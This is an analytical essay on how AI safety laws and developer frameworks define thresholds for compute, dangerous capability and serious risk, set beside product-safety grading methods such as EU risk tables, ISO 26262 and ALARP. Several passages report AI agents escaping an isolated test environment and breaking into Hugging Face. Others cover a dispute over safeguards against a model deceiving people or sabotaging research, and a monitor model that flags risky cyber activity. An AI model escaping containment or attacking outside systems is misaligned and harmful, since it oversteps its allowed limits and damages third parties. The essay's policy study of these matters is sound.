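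High casualty and damage thresholds mean companies don't have to assess every minor harm, but they can exclude incidents that give early warning. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the breach fell outside California's rules on disclosure and enforcement. OpenAI then asked the state to make developers monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording has no numerical threshold, so it would cover a break-in that did little damage, which is probably what a regulator needs for early warning.

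### Training compute as a proxy

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication). The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs to its "systemic risk" category if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Both laws use training compute, which can be measured, as a proxy for danger.

A developer can estimate compute before training starts. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about

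6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. An outsider can make a rough check from the hardware. If 20,000 chips each perform 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they perform 10¹⁹. They reach 10²⁵ operations in under 12 days and 10²⁶ in about 116 days.

SB 53 requires officials reviewing its definitions to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does better on all three criteria than a test of what a model can do, since nobody can run a capability test until the model exists. Compute is also a reasonable guide to capability, because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models.

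Training compute is an imperfect guide to a model's ability. A company that trains on poor data may use 2 × 10²⁶ operations to produce a mediocre model, which SB 53 will still cover. It is more worrying that the law can miss a capable model. A small model trained on a stronger model's outputs may acquire much of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. SB 53 counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, but it doesn't mention the compute that went into the stronger model. The count also doesn't rise when a user gives a finished model better tools or more time to work on a problem.

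A fixed compute threshold becomes a less accurate measure of danger each year as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves annually. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, so a developer could then build an equally dangerous model without crossing even the European threshold of 10²⁵. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would let more companies exceed 10²⁶ operations with models no longer near the frontier.

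SB 53 addresses part of the second problem by adding a revenue threshold. Only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, must publish and follow a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must still describe their models publicly and report certain incidents. This spares small companies some paperwork, but a start-up with little revenue and a very dangerous model is exempt from the main duty.

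The EU corrects individual errors more directly, because the Commission can designate models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations and providers of models above that threshold can object. Providers have less certainty as a result, since they can no longer determine their duties from the number alone. That tradeoff seems reasonable because compute is such a rough proxy for danger, as long as the Commission has enough staff to find dangerous models below the threshold.

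The Commission can also update the European threshold itself. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definition of a frontier model and to the revenue threshold every year from January 2027, but the legislature has to enact them. The department's annual review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. If prices rise by 3% a year and nobody amends the $1 billion figure in that definition, that sum will be worth only about $740 million in today's money after ten years.

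California's choices have influenced other states. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify* that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. They treat which companies to cover as a question California still has to work out.

### Thresholds for what a model can do

SB 53 leaves large developers to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical, in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Both are defined in words, but OpenAI uses numerical tests to apply them.

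In cybersecurity, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" (fairly well-defended ones) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, develop "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" that work against "many hardened real-world critical systems". Zero-day exploits use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Words such as "reasonably", "many" and "novel" leave plenty of room for borderline cases.

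An online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High threshold "pretty vague" and objects that AI could make human attackers much more effective before it automates anything. The threshold's wording may cover this, since it introduces the two kinds of automation with "including", which doesn't imply a complete list. But OpenAI built its tests around automation, so a model that mainly helps skilled people might still go undetected.

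OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and European rules, uses nearly the same wording for cyberattacks. Its threshold for biological and chemical weapons is based on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. If testers compared each new model with the previous one, every step might look too small to matter, and the company could cross the threshold without noticing, as in the sorites argument. A fixed baseline prevents this, though testers will find it harder each year to reconstruct what a novice could do in 2021.

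Other developers have used similar words. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. The company tested for this partly by comparing how well people planned such a project with and without its model. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework set a threshold at giving attackers "sufficient uplift" to cause severe harm. Its testers used an alert threshold below the actual one to leave time to respond.

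### How OpenAI tested for High

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company turned High into tests for a coding model that it released that February. OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It chose one test for each skill:

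- In professional capture-the-flag contests, the model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into deliberately vulnerable software.
- In the cyber range, the model attacks simulated computer networks in 15 scenarios. It passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts.
- In CVE-Bench, the model looks for real flaws in web applications. OpenAI used 34 challenges with three attempts at each and counted the average success rate, because this test is meant to measure consistency.

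The rule for passing matters as much as the choice of test. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would score 10% on average, but if one success in 16 attempts counts as a pass, it would have about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of passing a cyber range scenario. Counting a single success makes sense if attackers can try as often as they like, but less sense if one failed attempt alerts the defenders.

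GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 cyber range scenarios, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, passed eight. The two models did equally well in the capture-the-flag contests. On CVE-Bench the newer model scored 90% and the older one 87%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be due to chance. Yet OpenAI had decided that the older model wasn't consistent enough to be rated High, and that the newer one passed the thresholds on all three tests. The cyber range results are much better evidence that the models differ than the results of the other two tests.

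None of the tests fully matches the definition of High, which refers to "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI acknowledges that its cyber range lacked the defences and monitoring that might have stopped an attack, so it treats passing all three tests as necessary for High but not sufficient. In separate testing by the security company Irregular, the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints.

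### Treating a doubtful model as over the line

OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. In public, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said more simply that the model "hits 'high'" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*). Anthropic had taken a similar precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before establishing that the model needed them.

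The policy makes sense if a missed danger costs much more than an unnecessary safeguard. Suppose, with invented figures, that safeguards cost $10 million, and that they prevent an average of $200 million in harm if the model really is High and none if it isn't. If *p* is the probability that the model is High, the safeguards are worth having when

*p* × 200 > 10,

which means when *p* is greater than 5%. A developer with these costs should act long before it has proof.

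"Cannot rule out" doesn't state such a probability, and taken literally it would cover almost every model. OpenAI applies the phrase through tests, treating a model that fails any of them as below High and one that passes them all as High. This works only if a model that fails lacks the ability, but a model may also fail because it refused or because the testers gave it poor tools. To account for refusals, OpenAI counts them as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. To allow for poor tools, its *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

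The company described its doubt as a lack of evidence, which more testing could reduce. But some of the doubt may be about what the words mean. Even if everyone knew which networks the model could break into, they could still disagree about whether those networks were "reasonably hardened". A policy of caution lets the developer reach a decision under either kind of doubt, but it doesn't make the boundary sharp, since people can also disagree about when a danger is remote enough to rule out.

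Caution also burdens legitimate users. OpenAI used a second model to monitor GPT-5.3-Codex conversations for risky cyber activity. On a deliberately difficult test set, only about 24% of the responses that the monitor flagged belonged to the risky categories, though that share would differ in ordinary use. The rest might include responses to a security engineer trying to protect a company.

By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model might be High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' scores on a capture-the-flag test had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. When scores rise that fast, a company that waits for proof that a model is High may release the model before it has that proof.

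### The dispute over long-range autonomy

The High rating led the Midas Project, a watchdog group, to accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that a High rating in cybersecurity also required safeguards against the model itself deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place before release.

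OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not demonstrated this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous. The office of California's attorney general, who enforces the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

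If OpenAI is right that the wording had two readings, it was ambiguous rather than vague, and one added sentence could have fixed it. SB 53 allows a company to change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so OpenAI could have clarified the wording before the release. Instead, it explained its intended meaning in the system card for the model whose treatment depended on that meaning. Even if the explanation was sincere, outsiders have good reason to distrust an interpretation that a company announces when it benefits from it.

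The clarification also relies on a vague term, "long-range autonomy". OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability and used proxies such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. It also reported that a US government testing centre saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. That result makes long-range autonomy hard to rule out, though it doesn't prove it.

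OpenAI applied different burdens of proof to the two questions. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that capability. A developer might defend the difference by showing that the safeguards for long-range autonomy cost far more or prevent far less harm. Without such an argument, the result depends on which term the developer happens to treat cautiously, so a framework should state the burden of proof for each of its terms.

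### When a model becomes Critical

The breach of Hugging Face renewed the argument, this time about the higher level, Critical. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (Nolan 2026), several experts argued that the models involved seemed to have reached it. The framework commits OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that a plain reading supported this but saw a way to dispute it. The definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels", so perhaps a model also has to show that it can take deep control of an operating system. The phrase could also mean that an exploit of any severity counts. Neither reading settles the matter, because a model can also qualify by carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. Under that part of the definition,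 which doesn't mention severity, the dispute would be about whether Hugging Face was hardened and the attack was novel.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed its previous models as High, not Critical, but could not rule out Critical for another model, Astra, which had played no part in the breach. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

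The extra evidence seems to have removed most of the uncertainty here. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in one assessment the model combined flaws in a hardened operating system to gain greater control over it, which is close to what Johnston had thought a strict reading might require. Even so, OpenAI paraphrased the threshold in its announcement as finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" and left out "all severity levels", so someone who read only the announcement wouldn't know that the phrase had been disputed.

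The threshold affected the company's work. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and that its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. In it, OpenAI also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. SB 53's duty to publish reasons for a change within 30 days probably wouldn't apply to that revision, because OpenAI now names the separate *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the law.

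## Grading severity and likelihood to decide that a risk is serious

SB 53 leaves open how likely a catastrophe has to be before the risk is "material". EU product-safety law uses a table to settle a similar question. If a hairdryer has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone during its lifetime, the table classes the risk as "serious", and a national authority that acts against the hairdryer must alert the other member states. Safety engineers use many procedures like this, which replace one judgement about a vague word with several smaller ones about how an accident would happen, how bad it would be and how likely it is.

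### How the EU grades a product

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, as reproduced by EUR-Lex (2026), defines a serious risk as one that calls for "rapid intervention by the market surveillance authorities". This describes how authorities should respond to a serious risk, but not how they can recognise one. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) supplies a method, which national authorities have had to follow since December 2024:

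1. Describe a harm scenario, the chain of events through which the product hurts someone, in three to five steps.
2. Grade the injury from 1 to 4.
3. Estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates together.
4. Look up the severity and the probability in a table, which gives a low, medium, high or serious risk.
5. Repeat this for other scenarios and take the highest result.

The severity levels depend mainly on medical treatment and recovery:

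| Level | Harm to health |
|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | First aid is enough, and the person usually recovers completely |
| 2 (moderate) | May need a hospital visit but generally not a stay; affects functioning for up to six months |
| 3 (severe) | Normally needs a hospital stay and affects functioning for more than six months, or causes a permanent loss of function |
| 4 (life-threatening) | Is or could be fatal, affects reproduction, or causes more than about 10% disability |

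A cracked wrist that heals in five weeks is therefore a level 2 injury. Words such as "normally" still leave some doubt. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019), which contained the earlier guidelines, reduced that doubt by listing typical injuries at each level. It put a broken wrist at level 2, a broken ankle at level 3, and a bruise on the face at level 1, or level 2 if it exceeded 25 square centimetres. The 2024 regulation keeps the four levels but omits the list, which seems a loss.

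The final table combines severity with the probability that the scenario will happen during the product's lifetime:

| Probability | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 100 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
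| More than 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| More than 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| 1 in 1,000,000 or less | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Under the EU table, a risk is serious if the probability of harm is above 1 in 100 for a broken wrist, 1 in 1,000 for a lost finger or 1 in 10,000 for a death. In effect, this gives one death the same weight as ten lost fingers or a hundred broken wrists. People could reasonably disagree with that value judgement, but at least inspectors throughout the EU apply the same one.

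In the table, at a probability just above 1 in 100, moving an injury from level 1 to level 2 changes the risk from medium to serious, skipping "high". The Commission explained in 2019 that this happens because it adapted a method with five severity levels into one with four. Because of this jump, a dispute about whether a small burn needs a doctor can matter more than a dispute about whether a deep one will heal within six months.

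### A hammer and a socket protector

The 2019 guidelines work through the case of a hammer whose head is made of weak metal:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The head breaks at some point in the hammer's life | 1/10 |
| A piece hits the user | 1/10 |
| It hits the user on the head | 1/3 |
| It hits an eye | 1/20 |

Multiplying these gives 1/6,000. Losing sight in one eye is a level 3 injury, so the table gives a high risk, but not a serious one.

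The four fractions are not equally reliable. The first comes from a test of the metal, while the others are rough comparisons of area, such as the share of a person's head that the eyes take up. If the metal head broke half as often, the result would be 1/12,000 and the risk would be medium. If the assessor thought that flying pieces could blind both eyes, the injury would move to level 4 and the risk would be serious.

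The Commission recommended repeating the calculation with other plausible estimates. In one of its examples, a candle contains seeds that can catch fire, and the probability that someone dies from the fumes is 0.00675. Cutting one of the estimates from 5% to 0.1% still left a serious risk. The result is much less stable for a socket protector, a cover that keeps small children from poking metal objects into an electrical outlet. The cover could come off with a plug, and the guidelines put the chance that a child then dies at 27 in 160,000, or about 1 in 5,900, which is a serious risk. They assume that parents would fail to notice the missing cover one time in ten. If parents missed it only one time in twenty, the chance would be about 1 in 11,900 and the risk would drop to high. The classification therefore depends on how attentive parents are, which repeating the calculation can't establish.

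The socket protector's scenario has seven steps. An assessor who keeps adding steps can make almost any accident look unlikely, because each one multiplies the estimated probability by another fraction. The 2024 regulation allows no more than five steps and requires assessors to use the shortest path to harm.

Authorities can also skip the calculation for products that the regulation presumes to pose a serious risk. These include toys for children under three that have small parts, highly flammable fancy dress for children, and anything that a company has voluntarily recalled. The presumption also covers products linked to probable harm at level 3 or 4 if users can't "reasonably" be expected to protect themselves. The hammer may qualify, because a buyer can't see that the metal is weak, and its risk would then be serious even though the table gives only "high". An inspector who has calculated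 the risk may therefore still have to argue about what "reasonably" means.

### Integrity levels for cars

ISO 26262, the technical standard for faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, adds a third judgement. Engineers take a fault in a particular driving situation and rate how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm:

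| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Generally controllable |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare | At least 99% of drivers avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Less than 1% of operating time | At least 90% avoid harm |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | 1% to 10% of operating time | Fewer than 90% avoid harm |
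| 4 | (no such class) | More than 10% of operating time | (no such class) |

The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, which sets how rigorously engineers must design and test the system. The levels run from A, the least demanding, to D. The standard presents this as a grid, but adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, and 7 means A. For anything lower, ordinary quality management is enough. If any rating is 0, the fault needs no integrity level.

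The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights that go out at night on a winding country road. Suppose an engineer rates this as 3 for severity, 3 for exposure and 2 for controllability. The total is 8, so the lighting system needs level B. A colleague who thinks that fewer than 90% of drivers would stop safely rates controllability as 3, which raises the required level to C. A third engineer who agrees, and who also thinks that drivers spend more than a tenth of their time on dark roads, rates exposure as 4, which raises it to D.

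Companies have a strong reason to argue a borderline rating down. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, estimates that dropping from level D to C halves the effort of developing a product. Krisper finds exposure especially unclear, because engineers can measure it by how often a situation occurs or by how long it lasts. Someone who drives over a railway crossing on every trip, for five seconds each time, is in class 4 by frequency but no higher than class 2 by duration. The choice of measure therefore changes the required level by two, even when everyone agrees on the facts. Frequency can be unclear too. Class 2 means a few times a year for most drivers and class 3 means at least once a month for an average driver, so it isn't obvious which class fits a situation that arises six times a year.

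### Who decides what is acceptable

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, defines four severity categories. A mishap belongs to a category if it meets any one of the conditions in that row:

| Category | People | Environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant damage | $10 million or more |
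| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant damage | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost working day | Reversible moderate damage | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost working day | Minimal damage | Less than $100,000 |

These definitions are easier to apply than the word "serious", since a personnel office can count lost working days. But some of the groupings are strange. A cracked wrist that keeps a mechanic at home for one day is in the same category as one that takes five weeks to heal, and the loss of a $10 million radar is grouped with a death. The Department uses the combination of severity and probability to decide how senior an official must be to accept the risk, not whether the risk is acceptable.

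The medical device standard ISO 14971 leaves the criteria for acceptable risk to the manufacturer. The manufacturer has to take account of the law, the state of the art and the known concerns of patients and others, but the standard sets no numerical limit. Two companies could estimate the same 1 in 100,000 chance that an infusion pump gives a fatal overdose, and only one of them might consider it acceptable. Some freedom makes sense, because a risk worth taking with a heart pump would be unacceptable with a thermometer. The manufacturer also has to write its criteria into a plan, which makes it harder to change them after seeing the results, but the company that profits from the device still sets them.

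British law instead requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The leading interpretation of this phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner had died when the side of an underground road collapsed, and the Board objected that it couldn't afford to shore up every road in its mines. The Court of Appeal held the Board liable because it hadn't shown that securing this road would have cost too much. Lord Justice Asquith explained that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave the risk alone only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Engineers call a risk that passes this test "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

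Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 people work near a machine and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of dying in an accident with it. A guard would reduce this to 1 in 20,000. Over ten years it would prevent

20 × 10 × (1/5,000 − 1/20,000) = 0.03 deaths.

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the guard is worth £60,000. A guard that costs £100,000 would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, but under the gross-disproportion test the employer probably has to buy it, since it costs less than twice what it is worth. The employer could probably refuse a guard that costs £1 million, almost 17 times its worth. Nobody can say exactly where between these prices the disproportion becomes gross. Figures used at the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s ranged from two to ten times the benefit, but the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has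 not adopted a general multiplier.

In 2001 the Executive published figures for how much risk is tolerable. It suggested an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 per year for a worker's risk of death and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, and regarded a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 per year as broadly acceptable for either. A risk between these limits, such as the machine operators' 1 in 5,000, is tolerable only if it is ALARP. These figures are guidelines, not legal limits. They can't be compared directly with the EU table, because they are annual. A member of the public who faces a 1 in 10,000 risk each year from a product that lasts ten years faces about 1 in 1,000 over its lifetime.

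### When a table ranks risks the wrong way round

A risk matrix is a table that combines severity with likelihood. Krisper retells an example by Tony Cox, a risk analyst who published a well-known critique of these tables in 2008. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an earlier edition of the US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but an ounce counts as negligible damage, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high risk. Yet the first spills 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

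Someone could fix that case by adding up the spills before rating them. Cox's more general argument, which Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain, is harder to escape. Take a matrix with only two classes, low and high, for both frequency and severity. Two low ratings make a low risk, one low and one high make a medium risk, and two high ratings make a high risk. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 with the boundary at 0.5, and that worse accidents are rarer, so that the frequency and severity of each hazard add up to 0.75:

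| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Frequency × severity | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| B | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| C | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |

Hazard A is more than twice as large as B and four times as large as C, but the matrix ranks it below both. Under these assumptions, every hazard that the matrix rates as low has a product above 0.125, and every hazard it rates as medium has a product below 0.125. Using the matrix to decide whether a low or a medium risk is worse would therefore always give the wrong answer, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

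The example depends on a negative correlation between frequency and severity. Vatanpour and colleagues think this is common because companies and governments have already worked hardest to make the worst accidents rare. They looked for the problem in Canadian data on infections from blood transfusions, where the correlation was −0.81. The matrix ranked the real infections correctly, and errors appeared only after the researchers added four invented infections that fitted the overall pattern. However, none of the real infections fell into the upper risk categories, so the test had few chances to reveal mistakes. It also confirmed another of Cox's complaints, that one category can cover very different risks, since the infections rated "low" differed by a factor of 1,000.

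Defenders of matrices concede much of this. Julian Talbot (2018), writing as a practitioner, grants that they can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. Cox, in a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, allows that a matrix can be very useful when more severe risks are also more likely. Vatanpour and colleagues recommend keeping the matrix but using it to inform decisions rather than make them. Their advice seems right for sorting a long list of hazards when most are plainly trivial or plainly dangerous. It is less helpful to an EU inspector, because a result of "serious" has legal consequences.

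The two main European tables also avoid the worst problem in Cox's example. Their classes are mostly about ten times apart, so they don't put a frequency of 0.05 in the same class as one of 0.40. This spacing also partly answers Krisper's objection that engineers should not add class numbers because the numbers show only an order. For exposure and controllability in ISO 26262, moving up a class multiplies the quantity by roughly ten, so adding the classes approximates multiplying the quantities, as adding logarithms does. Severity has no such unit, so adding its class number to the others, which lets one class of severity offset one class of exposure, is a value judgement.

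### Whether two teams get the same answer

A scoring procedure is of limited use if two competent teams put different numbers into it, even if its arithmetic is sound. The best-known evidence concerns failure mode and effects analysis, which hospitals borrowed from aerospace and car manufacturing. A team lists the ways a process could go wrong, scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first.

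Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009), in *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, tested the method in a British hospital setting by having teams independently analyse the same process. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, the teams didn't reach similar conclusions about what could go wrong or how severe it would be. The disagreement over what could go wrong is more worrying, because better severity definitions wouldn't help a team grade a failure it hadn't thought of.

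*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012), by the same researchers, compares two teams' predictions with real incidents. The teams, at two teaching hospitals, had analysed what could go wrong when staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' records, nine were of kinds that neither team had listed, and seven of these were missed doses. The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams also gave higher severity scores. This doesn't prove the teams wrong, because staff don't report every incident, and those who did were grading what had happened rather than what might happen.

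Multiplying the scores adds further distortions. A failure that scores 3 for severity and 8 on each of the other two scales has the same product, 192, as one that scores 8 for severity and 3 and 8 on the others. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first product but only 24 to the second. Unlike the car engineers' sum, this calculation has no tenfold scale behind it to justify the difference.

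In *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) argue that the analysis has problems with validity and reliability in the car industry, as in aviation and chemical processing, and that few methods exist to overcome them. They propose making hazard ratings more objective. A company could, for example, tie the severity class to the speed of a collision, so that engineers debate the speed rather than the meaning of "severe".

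Controllability is harder to reduce to a rule because it depends on what ordinary drivers do. *Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* compared the ratings of 15 experts with the judgements of 49 untrained drivers in seven simulated scenarios of partially automated driving, and examined whether the experts' ratings stayed the same on a retest. A company needs both comparisons because an expert can be consistent and still misjudge how people react when a car brakes by itself.

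Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that team members' scores varied considerably, and that different ways of combining the scores ranked different failures highest. They recommend that teams discuss their scores until they agree. Discussion reveals missing facts, but members should record their own scores first, so that someone can still measure their agreement with kappa.

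### What still works for general-purpose AI

These methods already apply to some AI products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) count chatbots as products and cover risks to mental health, such as depression and anxiety. The guidelines aren't binding, but they suggest that an inspector could have to grade a chatbot's risks with the same table used for physical products such as hammers.

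Developers can still write harm scenarios for a general-purpose model, but the list will be much less complete because the model has far more uses than a hammer. If hospital teams can overlook missed doses in a process they know well, a developer will overlook much more. The severity scale also still works for illness and injury. Depression that puts someone in hospital and stops them working for eight months is at level 3, whatever caused it. For other kinds of harm, the regulation has only phrases such as "significant negative effect", which raise the original problem of vagueness again.

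Estimating the probability is where the method breaks down. Suppose a chatbot gives a user a dangerously high dose of a drug and the user dies. The figures below are invented, but someone could defend either end of each range:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks about a dose at some point | 1/10 | 1/2 |
| The chatbot gives a dangerous answer | 1/10,000 | 1/100 |
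| The user follows it without checking | 1/20 | 1/2 |
| The user dies | 1/20 | 1/4 |

The low estimates give 1 in 40,000,000, which is a low risk, while the high estimates give 1 in 1,600, which is a serious one. The 2019 guidelines advised assessors to err on the safe side if the risk level changes easily, but a developer who did so would classify almost every scenario for a general-purpose model as serious, and the table would no longer separate serious risks from lesser ones. Records of conversations can narrow the first range, and testing can narrow the second. Such evidence helps most when a company sells the model for one purpose, such as answering questions in a pharmacy. It helps less against people who deliberately search for inputs that make the model fail, since the frequency of failure then depends on how hard they try.

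The EU table grades risk by the probability that one product harms someone. Assessors consider the number of products sold only later, when they decide what to do. The table would therefore rate a chatbot with a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of killing each user as low risk, even if it had 100 million users and killed about 50 of them. The method also uses only the highest-risk scenario instead of adding scenarios together. The Commission defended this in 2019 by arguing that an assessor could invent hundreds of scenarios and raise the total without limit. That argument is reasonable for a simple product such as a folding chair, but a general-purpose model really can cause harm in hundreds of rare ways.

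Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that some AI technologies pose deep uncertainties more than risks, meaning that nobody can calculate either the probability or the impact. The argument is more convincing for a model's effect on elections than for wrong drug doses, which testers can at least count.

MIL-STD-882E grades software risk without a failure probability, on the grounds that past data can't supply one. It instead combines severity with how much control the software has. The control categories run from software that acts alone, leaving nobody time to intervene, down to software with no effect on safety. The result determines how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software. The same AI model would get a low control category if it only summarised a nurse's notes and the highest if it set an infusion pump by itself. A company can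 assign a category to each deployment without knowing how often the model makes mistakes. But the category for the summarising model will be too low if the nurse doesn't really read the summaries.

The ALARP test can also be applied when the probability of harm is uncertain, at least if the safeguard is cheap. Suppose a developer could make the chatbot send every question about doses to a verified drug database for £50,000. At £2 million per death prevented, this is worth doing if it prevents at least 0.025 deaths on average. With 10 million users, that means reducing each user's risk of death by an average of 1 in 400 million, and the developer doesn't need a precise estimate to conclude that the safeguard will probably do so. An expensive safeguard, such as delaying a model for a year, is much harder to judge because the answer then depends on the unknown probability.

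## Applying a definition to an event

Somebody still has to decide whether a legal definition covers an event after it has happened, even though nobody has to estimate its probability any more. In July 2026, AI agents built on two OpenAI models left the isolated environment where the company was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

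The EU and California both require AI developers to report certain incidents to the authorities. These duties are new; as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted them for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. It is doubtful whether the EU or California law required OpenAI to report an attack on an outside company by agents that were supposed to be contained, although such an attack seems an obvious thing to report.

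### The EU's "serious incident"

Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission. OpenAI had not released one of the two models, but Andrš (2026) explains in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover it anyway. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes.

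**Death or serious harm to health.** Nobody died or fell ill because of the breach, as far as anyone has reported.

**Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** Many companies depend on Hugging Face, and EU law counts some cloud services as essential, so a lawyer could argue that the platform is critical. But the disruption would also have to be irreversible, which, taken literally, excludes even a week-long failure if the service recovers.

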